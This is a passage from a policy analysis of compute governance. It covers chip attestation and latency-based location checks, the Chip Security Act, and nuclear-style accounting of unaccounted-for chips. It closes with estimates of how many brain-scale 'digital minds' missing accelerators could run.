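Inspectors can also test a chip's device key over a network, a process called attestation. Nvidia offers this as part of Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring data-centre chips. According to Nvidia, a small program (the agent) on each server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs using a certificate stored on the device. The agent sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values expected for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on request.

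A pass is good evidence that a genuine chip had power at that moment and was running approved firmware. It doesn't show where the chip was or who was using it.

Remote checks could replace sampling for the chips they reach. A computer can check all 100,000 chips at a site as easily as 300, so the checks would reveal even one missing chip, provided that chip's key was still secret.

### Working out where a chip is

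Satellite positioning is unreliable for locating chips in a data centre because the signals often can't get through the walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. It recommends locating a chip by measuring how long messages take to travel between it and trusted servers, called landmarks, at known places.

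Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a message takes T milliseconds to go one way, the chip can be no more than D kilometres from the landmark, where

D = 200 × T

Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and gets a signed reply after 4 milliseconds. The one-way time is at most 2 milliseconds, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. That rules out China but not Singapore, which is about 300 kilometres away.

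Real networks are slower than this because messages take indirect routes and wait in queues. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times further away. For a chip in Shanghai, a landmark in Seoul would produce a limit of 35,600 kilometres, which excludes nowhere on Earth. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the chips and well connected to them.

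Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. To set a limit that no cheat could physically beat, an inspector would have to assume that speed, which widens the circle around Kuala Lumpur to 600 kilometres. IAPS experimented with real network times and found that this stricter test would often, perhaps more than half the time, fail to clear chips that were where they should be. Because a failed test only means that a forbidden location can't be ruled out, inspectors would have to follow up with many honest owners.

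A cheat can easily add delay, but this only makes the chip look further away, so it can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be within 400 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur. Added delay is more useful against systems that estimate a chip's actual position from the delays to many landmarks. IAPS cites research in which attackers shifted such an estimate by up to 1,000 kilometres and had a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. In another study, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimate by about 700 kilometres.

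These errors matter less for export controls, which mainly depend on whether a chip is in China, than for a chip ledger, which has to record the building it is in. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to a Tech Times report relayed by Voltgrid News in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An operator could therefore move accelerators from a declared data centre to a secret one in the same city, and they would still pass the location check.

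### Chips that don't reply

Neither kind of remote check works on a chip without power. A spare in a crate can't sign a message, and neither can a failed chip. A chip running on an isolated network doesn't reply either, though it could still run a digital mind, which would not need an internet connection. If 97,000 of a site's 100,000 accelerators reply, the other 3,000 could be in storage, broken, secretly in use on the site, or in another country.

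Inspectors should therefore treat the replies as a partial count and visit the site to find the rest. The register's rules could also require owners to show an inspector any chip that has not replied by a set deadline. Otherwise an owner could take a chip off the network and never have to account for it.

NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, an ordinary management tool, can conflict with this rule. According to its release notes, customers have been able since version 1.7 to set the service to automatically remove machines that have been offline for a period they choose. This is convenient for a company with old servers, but in a register it would be a write-off without proof. The option is off by default, and the removed machines still appear in inventory reports, where an auditor could look for them.

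An earlier version reported duplicate serial numbers for Nvidia's GB200 chips, an error Nvidia later fixed. In a register that used serial numbers as its main identifier, two chips with the same number could have looked like one, leaving inspectors to explain a false shortage. Customers can also request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. The signature would stop a customer from secretly editing the report, but the report would still omit chips on which the customer had never installed the agent.

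### How far Fleet Intelligence has spread

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. It became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. These companies would have to be able to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

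The software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by then. Epoch AI's estimates imply that this was about 1 per cent of the 9.5 million or so accelerators Nvidia sold between 2022 and October 2025, and a smaller share of everything sold by November 2026. That coverage is not much more than the roughly 86,000 GPUs Nvidia had catalogued at Megaspeed alone. Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside Nvidia has checked the 100,000 figure.

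The number of chips whose identity can be verified may be lower still. Fleet Intelligence monitors several generations of chips, but Nvidia supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. That excludes the 4 million Hopper packages that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. The restriction may be in the software, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s, which are Hopper chips.

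The covered chips are also unrepresentative of the rest. Until the new requirement takes effect, they belong to customers who chose to install the software, and a company with something to hide would not have volunteered. Even if all 100,000 passed every test, inspectors could conclude almost nothing about the millions of others.

Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which models it will cover, what will happen to a company that refuses, or how it will verify locations during audits. Chinascope, relaying Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported that the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that it is about as accurate as ordinary internet location services. That would usually be enough to identify the country a chip is in.

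### The Chip Security Act

Eight American lawmakers from both parties want to make such checks compulsory. They introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard.

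The bill did not become law on its own, but by November 2026 the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include it in the final version. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

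As drafted, the Act would allow three ways of tracking chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026): facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. A company attestation is the company's own statement, unlike a cryptographic attestation from a chip. If the final rules accept company attestations, a company could comply without anyone independently checking its physical inventory.

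The Act would also leave large gaps in a world register. It applies to chips sent abroad, so it would not count those in American data centres. The draft excludes consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and American law can't make Huawei report on chips it makes and sells in China.

### Objections to remote checks

Foreign buyers fear that a tracking feature could give the United States hidden access to their chips. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, and the company replied that they contained no "kill switches" or back doors. Transformer points out that measuring signal delay requires neither. Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent so that customers can inspect it, and says the agent can't change a server's settings. According to CSIS, the draft Act prohibits features that could disable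 a chip without due process.

These assurances don't fully answer the fear. The agent also collects data on how heavily customers use their chips, so customers who accept it have to trust Nvidia with that data. Some supporters of tracking also want more control over the chips. Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review he plans a stricter bill under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate. A foreign government could reasonably worry that accepting location checks now would make it easier to impose remote shutdowns later.

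In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on his account. Its decision to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible, but the software has not been tested on millions of chips whose owners are trying to deceive it.

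Cost is a weaker objection. IAPS estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Another IAPS estimate, quoted by Transformer, is for 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 10 million chips, even $12.5 million a year would be $1.25 per chip. Follow-up visits would probably cost more than the servers, especially if half the honest owners failed the strict distance test.

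The draft Act allows 180 days for compliance, but major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, and AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes his view that Nvidia would need only a firmware update. The update would help only with chips whose owners install it, and a smuggler has no reason to do so unless the chip won't work without it.

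Key extraction is a more serious technical problem. If somebody copied the private key from an accelerator in Malaysia, a cheap computer there could answer the landmarks with the right signatures and timing while the accelerator ran in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by physical fingerprints instead of keys. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. It would also have to work on chips that had aged or were running hot.

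A spot check could make key theft riskier. Each copied key lets one chip leave its recorded site, so a thief who wanted to move 1,000 accelerators out of 100,000 would need 1,000 copied keys. Inspectors who checked 300 randomly chosen slots at the site would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was empty or held a substitute.

A state can also refuse to take part. IAPS stresses that its method lets owners make claims that others can verify, but does not let anyone monitor chips without the owner's cooperation. A government might refuse to connect military or intelligence computers to foreign servers. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the Act, replies that periodic on-site audits could cover offline data centres. But a government that refuses the connection may not admit foreign inspectors either, and its chips would then stay on the list unverified. Chipmakers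 could refuse to sell it more chips, though this would not affect those it already had.

### Looking for undeclared sites

To find chips that were never registered, inspectors have to look for the buildings that hold them. Electricity use is one clue. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 10 megawatts, as much as roughly 8,000 American homes. A power company would notice, unless the operator had its own generators or put the chips inside a factory that already used a lot of electricity. The operator could also avoid notice by dividing the chips among 50 buildings, each drawing about as much power as a large supermarket.

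Splitting up the chips would hamper a secret project to train a large model, but it might not hamper someone running many separate digital minds if each fitted on a few servers.

Satellite images can reveal new substations, rows of cooling units and waste heat. They are much more useful for finding large new buildings than for counting the chips inside, as Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips suggests. Analysts looking for a secret site would not know which roofs to examine, and 200 chips in an old office block might need no visible new equipment.

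Informants can reveal sites that satellites miss. The world learned of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed it. A secret data centre would need builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. If each of 50 people had a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 39 per cent. With five people, it would be 5 per cent.

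No reliable detection rate seems to exist for secret data centres. The closest published figure is the detection rate of about 25 per cent that Epoch AI assumes for chip smuggling. Nuclear history can't provide a rate either, because nobody knows how many secret nuclear facilities were never found.

Any assumed detection rate also has to specify a period and a site size. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a large site, their chance of finding it within three years would be 49 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, which might be more realistic for a small site, the three-year chance would be 14 per cent. Combining power records, satellite images and informants would improve the odds, but less than it might appear, because an operator who moves into an existing building and hires only a few trusted people makes all three less likely to work.

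## How large the unexplained remainder would be

Plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder finish most years with some material unaccounted for (MUF), even when nobody has stolen anything. Nuclear inspectors have therefore worked out how large a loss must be for the accounts to reliably show it. The calculation for missing chips would have to be different, because measurement error would cause very little of the gap between the records and the count.

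### How errors add up at a plutonium plant

Sigma MUF is the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce. If a plant had lost nothing and its staff repeated the year's measurements many times, MUF would differ slightly each time, and about two-thirds of the results would lie within one sigma of zero.

Each term in the material balance has its own error. Independent errors add in quadrature, which means squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root:

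σMUF = √(σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²)

If the opening and closing inventories are each uncertain by 10 kg, the additions by 60 kg and the removals by 50 kg, sigma MUF is √(100 + 3,600 + 2,500 + 100), or about 79 kg. This is less than the 130 kg obtained by adding the four uncertainties, because independent errors often partly cancel.

Errors with a common cause add directly. Suppose a plant measures 8,000 kg of plutonium in 100 batches of 80 kg, with an error of 1 per cent, or 0.8 kg, on each batch. If the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by √100 × 0.8 = 8 kg. If they all come from one badly calibrated instrument, the total is uncertain by 100 × 0.8 = 80 kg. The IAEA calls these random and systematic errors, and points out that repeating a measurement reduces only the random kind. (A shared error can also do no harm. If the same instrument overstates what enters and what leaves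 by equal amounts, MUF stays the same.)

### The 3.3-sigma rule

Inspectors have to decide how large MUF must be before they raise an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.645 sigma will cause false alarms 5 per cent of the time when no material has been diverted.

If a thief takes an amount L, MUF will scatter around L instead of around zero. Measurement error could still pull it back below the alarm and hide the theft. To keep the chance of that down to 5 per cent, L has to be another 1.645 sigma above the alarm:

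L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an overall error of 1 per cent, the standard deviation (sigma) is 80 kg. The smallest loss that inspectors would catch with 95 per cent probability is 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. If somebody took one significant quantity, the alarm would go off about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if nobody had taken anything.

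Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a similar calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT, who in 1990 arrived at 246 kg for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant. This figure implies that Miller expected the plant to handle about 7.5 tonnes a year. The IAEA once used the 3.29-sigma formula to set a realistic target for each plant, but later dropped it. Lyman suggests that dropping the formula could be seen as a way of hiding how little the accounts could detect.

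Inspectors can move the alarm, but they gain less than one might expect. The table shows the results for the same 8-tonne plant.

| Alarm set at | False-alarm rate | Loss caught with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sigma (80 kg) | 16% | 212 kg |
| 1.645 sigma (132 kg) | 5% | 263 kg |
| 3 sigma (240 kg) | 0.1% | 372 kg |

Lyman thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airport passengers have since 11 September 2001. But tripling the false-alarm rate would reduce the smallest detectable loss by only a fifth. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) also warns that operators who face frequent false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

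Closing the balance more often helps more. In one week the plant would handle about 154 kg, with a sigma of 1.5 kg, so inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. These figures leave out the error in measuring the plutonium still inside the equipment, which can be large. A full inventory takes about a week, so a plant can't stop for one every week. Operators instead estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs, a method known as near-real-time accountancy. According to the 2014 conference paper *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*, inspectors introduced this method at the main plutonium plants on Japan's Tokai site from 1999 because ordinary accounts could not give high confidence of detecting a diversion in time.

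Slow thefts remain difficult to detect. CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, points out that a MUF below one significant quantity each year can exceed one over several years. Adding up the yearly figures would help only if the errors were independent. If the same faulty instrument caused them each year, sigma would grow as fast as the total.

### The record at Tokai, Rokkasho and Sellafield

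In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than it should have since opening in 1977, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). This cumulative shipper–receiver difference was about 26 significant quantities, or about 3 per cent of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted in that time.

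Two months later the government reduced the figure to 59 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the science ministry blamed a computational error and said there was no fear that anyone had removed plutonium. Lyman gives the breakdown: 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into another element, and 12 kg was stuck to the metal tubes that had held the fuel. He doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

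A separate fuel plant at Tokai had a MUF of about 69 kg by 1994. Plutonium powder had been sticking to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle it. The operator could measure the powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg. This was more than a significant quantity, so the IAEA couldn't rule out a theft even if the powder explained the whole gap. The operator spent $100 million replacing the gloveboxes, and in November 1996 announced that it had cut the MUF to less than 10 kg.

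At full capacity, the Rokkasho plant would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project there, said a 1 per cent error would mean an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues cite her view that even an error of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent would leave the system far from its goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. By the 3.29-sigma rule, the smallest detectable loss at an error of 0.7 per cent would be 184 kg.

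The leak at THORP, a reprocessing plant on Britain's Sellafield site, shows that a large gap can be real even when nothing has been stolen. A pipe broke and spilled 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel into a sealed concrete cell, so the plutonium was still inside the building. The liquid contained about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, according to the safety regulator's findings in World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. (Lyman gives 190 kg, an earlier estimate.)

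THORP's operator learned of the leak in April 2005, at least eight months after it began, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. Nuclear accounting staff had noticed an abnormal shipper–receiver difference in March, while several safety instruments were not working properly. The accounts did reveal the loss, but far too late to meet the IAEA's one-month detection goal. In 2001 the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy at the plant as "fully operational".

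Two months before the discovery, an audit had reported another 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield. The operator said this did not mean that any material had left its plants. None of these cases produced evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not rule it out, and the explanations took years at Tokai.

### Why sigma can't set a limit for chips

Accelerators come in whole packages, so an inspector who counts correctly has no measurement error. Even careless counting would add little uncertainty. Suppose inspectors counting 19 million packages worldwide missed one in every thousand and counted another one in every thousand twice, with each mistake independent of the others. The total would have a standard deviation of about 195 packages, and under the 3.29-sigma rule inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of about 640.

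That looks far better than the result for plutonium, but it covers only counting mistakes. An owner who leaves a building with 5,000 accelerators off the opening declaration does so deliberately, and could equally have left off 50,000. An honest mistake elsewhere might offset a badly weighed batch of plutonium, but it will not offset this omission.

The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a theft. In "diversion into MUF", the thief leaves a true gap in the accounts and hopes that inspectors will blame measurement error. A chip thief can't do this, because an item facility should have no gap. The IAEA applies its statistical evaluation of MUF only to bulk facilities. In "diversion into D", the accounts still list the missing material as present, and inspectors can find the loss only by checking the containers themselves. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case would be an example.

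An analyst could still assign probabilities to deliberate concealment, as Epoch AI does for smuggling. But Epoch AI's estimated range depends on guesses about how often investigators catch smugglers, whereas a laboratory can estimate measurement error by testing a known sample. Smugglers can also change tactics after learning what investigators look for.

### Adding up what might be missing

Anyone who wants a limit on unaccounted-for chips therefore has to list the ways a chip can leave the account, put a high figure on each and add them up:

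U = O + P + T + D + F

| Term | Chips it includes |
|---|---|
| O, undeclared opening stock | Those missing from the account on the day it starts |
| P, undeclared production | Those that factories make afterwards and don't report |
| T, untraced transfers | Those that leave their recorded holder without a confirmed new one, including reported thefts |
| D, unproven disposals | Those that owners report as dead without proof |
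| F, false items | Those still listed at a site but missing or replaced by dummies |

U is not the same as MUF, since a balance can close at zero however many chips are missing under O, P or D.

Two rules prevent double counting. Every chip that went missing before the account opened is counted under O, however it disappeared. A chip that goes missing later is counted under the earliest break in its record. If a factory secretly makes an accelerator in March, a broker smuggles it abroad in May and the buyer scraps it in December, the accelerator counts once, under P.

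An analyst could easily break the second rule in the Supermicro case. An inspector who found the alleged dummy servers might list them under F, but an estimate of smuggling would already include the real ones under T. A working register could prevent this by allowing each chip identifier to appear only once, but an analyst using estimates has to remove the overlap by hand.

The terms should add directly, not in quadrature, because hidden production and untraced sales both leave chips outside the account and so don't cancel each other. Unrecorded chips found at one site also don't reduce the number missing from another.

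### Three versions of the 2025 account

In the following cases, a hypothetical account opens on 1 January 2025 with 9.5 million H100e and closes on 31 December with 20 million. The closing figure is Epoch AI's estimate, and the opening figure comes from the rough split between years used earlier to estimate retirements. All shares below are percentages of the recorded 20 million.

#### Public data only

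The first case uses what outsiders can learn today. It assumes that the sales estimates miss computing power equal to 22 per cent of the recorded amount. Ten points allow for errors in the estimates, somewhat more than the 7 per cent by which Epoch AI's model fell short of Nvidia's own figures. Another ten are for makers that Epoch AI doesn't track. The last two are for production that factories hide, about as much as they could hide by reporting a 44 per cent yield as 43 per cent.

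| Term | Calculation | Source of the figures | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 22% of 9.5 million, plus 419,000 smuggled by the end of 2024 | Assumption; top of Epoch AI's range | 2,510,000 |
| P | 22% of 10.5 million | Assumption | 2,310,000 |
| T | 1,289,000 smuggled in 2025, plus 2% of 20 million resold without a public record | Top of Epoch AI's range; invented resale rate | 1,690,000 |
| D | 5% of 20 million | Invented write-off rate | 1,000,000 |
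| F | 2% of 20 million | Invented | 400,000 |
| Total | | | 7,910,000 |

The unexplained remainder would total 40 per cent of the recorded stock. The largest term is the undeclared opening stock, but undeclared production is nearly as large, and both arise mainly because public sales estimates are weak. Smuggled chips don't overlap with the 22 per cent, because their makers sold them and the sales estimates include them.

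Most of the 7.9 million H100e would probably be in ordinary use. If Epoch AI has underestimated Google's purchases, for example, the extra chips are presumably in Google's data centres. Similarly, the plutonium on the floor at THORP was missing from the accounts but had not left the plant. The write-off figure of a million H100e for 2025 is high, because most of the stock was less than two years old. The survival curve used earlier would give about 350,000 H100e of retirements that year.

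The total is too low in another respect, because public data can show roughly how many chips a company bought but rarely show whether a particular chip is still where the company says it is. If inspectors counted a chip as explained only if someone had verified its location, nearly the whole stock would be unexplained. The 40 per cent figure therefore assumes that most large owners are honest about what they hold.

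#### Makers' records opened to an inspector

If every chipmaker, including those in China, gave an inspector its production and sales records, the inspector would no longer need to estimate sales from revenue and would have figures for the smaller makers. That would remove 20 of the 22 percentage points. The other two would remain because a maker that hides production would also leave it out of its records.

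The opening term falls to 610,000 H100e, of which 419,000 are smuggled chips, and undeclared production falls to 210,000. Assuming that half of the chips owners write off went back to their makers under warranty, the inspector can check those too, and unproven disposals fall to 500,000.

Untraced transfers stay at 1.69 million, because a maker's records usually end with the first buyer, as Gigabyte's did for the rack found in Shanghai. False items stay at 400,000, because sales records don't show whether a slot in a data centre is empty.

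The remainder totals 3.4 million H100e, or 17 per cent of the stock, and untraced transfers make up half of it. If the records were honest, the inspector would have cut the remainder by more than half without visiting any data centres. If Huawei refused to take part, the inspector would have to rely on Epoch AI's estimates for the company. The upper ends of those estimates for 2024 and 2025 together are 150,000 H100e above the medians, though the range for 2025 is probably too narrow.

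#### A universal register with certified disposal

The last case is the most demanding. Every country joins, both sides confirm each sale, inspectors check factories and data centres, and no chip leaves the register as dead until someone has certified its destruction. All the rates below are assumptions:

- Holders fail to declare 5 per cent of the opening stock, including chips smuggled earlier. That is 475,000 H100e.
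- Factories hide 0.5 per cent of their production instead of 2 per cent, because inspectors examine rejected dies and compare output with memory supplies. That is 53,000.
- Transfers without a confirmed recipient come to 0.5 per cent of the closing stock, or 100,000.
- One in twenty of the million H100e written off lacks proof of destruction, for example because of a fire or a forged certificate. That is 50,000.
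- False items come to no more than 10,000 packages of 2.5 H100e each, or 25,000.

Statistics can support only the figure for false items. If inspectors could recognise every dummy, the roughly 5,700 random checks calculated earlier would probably reveal a loss of 10,000 packages, even one that someone had deliberately concealed.

The total is about 703,000 H100e, or 3.5 per cent of the stock, and the undeclared opening stock accounts for two-thirds of it.

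| Term | Public data | Makers' records | Universal register |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, undeclared opening stock | 2,510,000 | 610,000 | 475,000 |
| P, undeclared production | 2,310,000 | 210,000 | 53,000 |
| T, untraced transfers | 1,690,000 | 1,690,000 | 100,000 |
| D, unproven disposals | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| F, false items | 400,000 | 400,000 | 25,000 |
| Total | 7,910,000 | 3,410,000 | 703,000 |
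| Share of recorded stock | 40% | 17% | 3.5% |

The 3.5 per cent figure for chips happens to be close to the figure for the 8-tonne plutonium plant, where a theft would have to reach 3.3 per cent of yearly throughput to be detected with 95 per cent probability. The plutonium figure follows from measurement errors that laboratories have tested, while the chip figure depends on assumptions about how honest and careful the world's chip owners are.

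### A fixed percentage of a growing stock

A remainder of 3.5 per cent would become much larger in absolute terms as the world made more chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. The table starts with the universal register's result and assumes this growth rate continues.

| Years later | World stock | Remainder at a constant 3.5% | Remainder if the opening gap stays fixed |
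|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 0.7 million | 0.7 million |
| 1 | 52 million | 1.8 million | 1.1 million |
| 2 | 135 million | 4.7 million | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 352 million | 12.3 million | 4.5 million |

The last column is more realistic, because nobody can add to the opening stock after the register opens. It keeps the 475,000 undeclared H100e fixed and holds the other four terms at a combined 1.1 per cent of the stock as it grows. After three years the remainder has fallen from 3.5 per cent of the stock to 1.3 per cent, but it contains more than six times as much computing power as it did at the start. Almost nine-tenths of it now comes from chips that entered the register, or should have, after it opened.

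The register's keepers would have to reduce the remainder to 0.2 per cent of the stock to keep it at 0.7 million H100e for three years. A regulator who reported only the percentage could therefore claim steady progress while the computing power outside the account kept rising. If the regulator had only the makers' records, and the remainder stayed at 17 per cent of the stock, the remainder would reach 60 million H100e, three times the stock at the end of 2025.

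### Changing the two weakest assumptions

The least reliable inputs are the share of the opening stock that nobody declares and the share of chips that inspectors lose track of in later transfers. Nobody has measured either share, and both depend on people with a reason to hide the true figures. The table shows results for the universal register as these two shares vary and all other inputs stay fixed.

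| Undeclared share of opening stock | Untraced transfers: 0.1% of closing stock | Untraced transfers: 0.5% | Untraced transfers: 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 240,000 (1.2%) | 320,000 (1.6%) | 820,000 (4.1%) |
| 5% | 620,000 (3.1%) | 700,000 (3.5%) | 1.2 million (6.0%) |
| 15% | 1.57 million (7.9%) | 1.65 million (8.3%) | 2.15 million (10.8%) |

The largest result is about nine times the smallest. A 15 per cent omission would be hard to detect even if the register worked perfectly afterwards, so inspectors would gain more from checking old purchase orders and delivery notes than from recounting declared chips.

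When only the makers' records are open, the unexplained total depends most on smuggling. The calculation used the upper ends of Epoch AI's ranges, which have about a one-in-twenty chance of being too low even if its model is sound. With Epoch AI's medians of 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, the total would fall from 3.4 million to 2.3 million, or 12 per cent of the stock. If smugglers had moved twice as much as the upper ends, the total would rise to 5.1 million, or 26 per cent.

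The universal register also depends on every country taking part. If China stayed out, inspectors would have to add its computing power to the remainder. Epoch AI estimates China's share of the world total at about 10 per cent, which could be 2 million H100e. The remainder would then rise from 0.7 million to as much as 2.7 million H100e, or about 14 per cent of the stock. China's absence would add more to the remainder than all the other failures in the third case combined.

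## How many digital minds the missing chips could run

To convert missing chips into digital minds, an authority would divide their computing power by the amount that each mind needs:

minds running in real time = missing H100e × operations per second per H100e ÷ operations per second per mind

The examples here use 660,000 H100e, Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. This is close to the 703,000 H100e left unexplained under a universal register. The computation that a mind needs is far more uncertain than the number of chips.

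### How much computation a mind might need

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

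Most of the estimates Carlsmith reviews start from the brain's synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and one signal per second, which gives 10¹⁵ operations per second if each signal takes one operation. Carlsmith warns that such estimates share one basic approach, so if it is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

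Carlsmith also considers methods that don't count synapses. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the retina's work and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may work differently from the rest of the brain. Another method uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. A brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 2 × 10²² bits per second, and Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this limit.

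Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, instead considered scanning a particular brain and building software that reproduces its internal workings. The computing power needed depends on how much detail the software has to include.

| Level of detail | What the software tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
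| Spiking network | Every neuron and synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical state of small sections of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | The same, plus about 100 chemicals in each section | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| Single molecules | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants expected the right level to lie between the spiking network and the metabolome. Carlsmith suspects that the choice of participants influenced this result. The question was still open when *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field.

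The two studies differ partly because Carlsmith's software can use any method that gets the tasks done, while an emulation has to copy the brain's own method. They also count operations differently. Tegmark counts one operation each time a signal reaches a synapse, about once a second. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network updates every synapse 1,000 times a second, with ten operations per update, which is 10,000 times as many operations. With 10¹⁵ synapses, that comes to 10¹⁹ operations per second, so their figure of 10¹⁸ appears to be ten times too low, as Carlsmith points out.

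Neither study shows that software running at any of these speeds would be conscious. Carlsmith explicitly excludes consciousness and moral status from his definition of a task. The 2007 workshop set aside theory of mind and ethics, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that researchers could learn everything about the brain's parts without discovering how they produce consciousness. A program that matches a person at every task might experience nothing, and a much smaller program might suffer.

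If simpler minds also matter, the number of minds the missing chips could run is much higher. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that a mouse has 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a person. If the computation needed falls in proportion, hardware that could run one human emulation could run 1,000 mouse emulations.

### The conversion

The table assumes that one H100e performs 10¹⁵ (1,000 trillion) operations per second, which is close to the 16-bit speed that the MIRI draft treaty uses for an H100. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion, but according to Spheron, a GPU rental company, that figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut for calculations in which half of certain numbers are zero.

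| Operations per second per mind | Basis | Minds in real time on 660,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 66 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's best guess | 660,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of Carlsmith's range | 6,600 |
| 10¹⁸ | Spiking network | 660 |
| 10²² | Electrophysiology | None |

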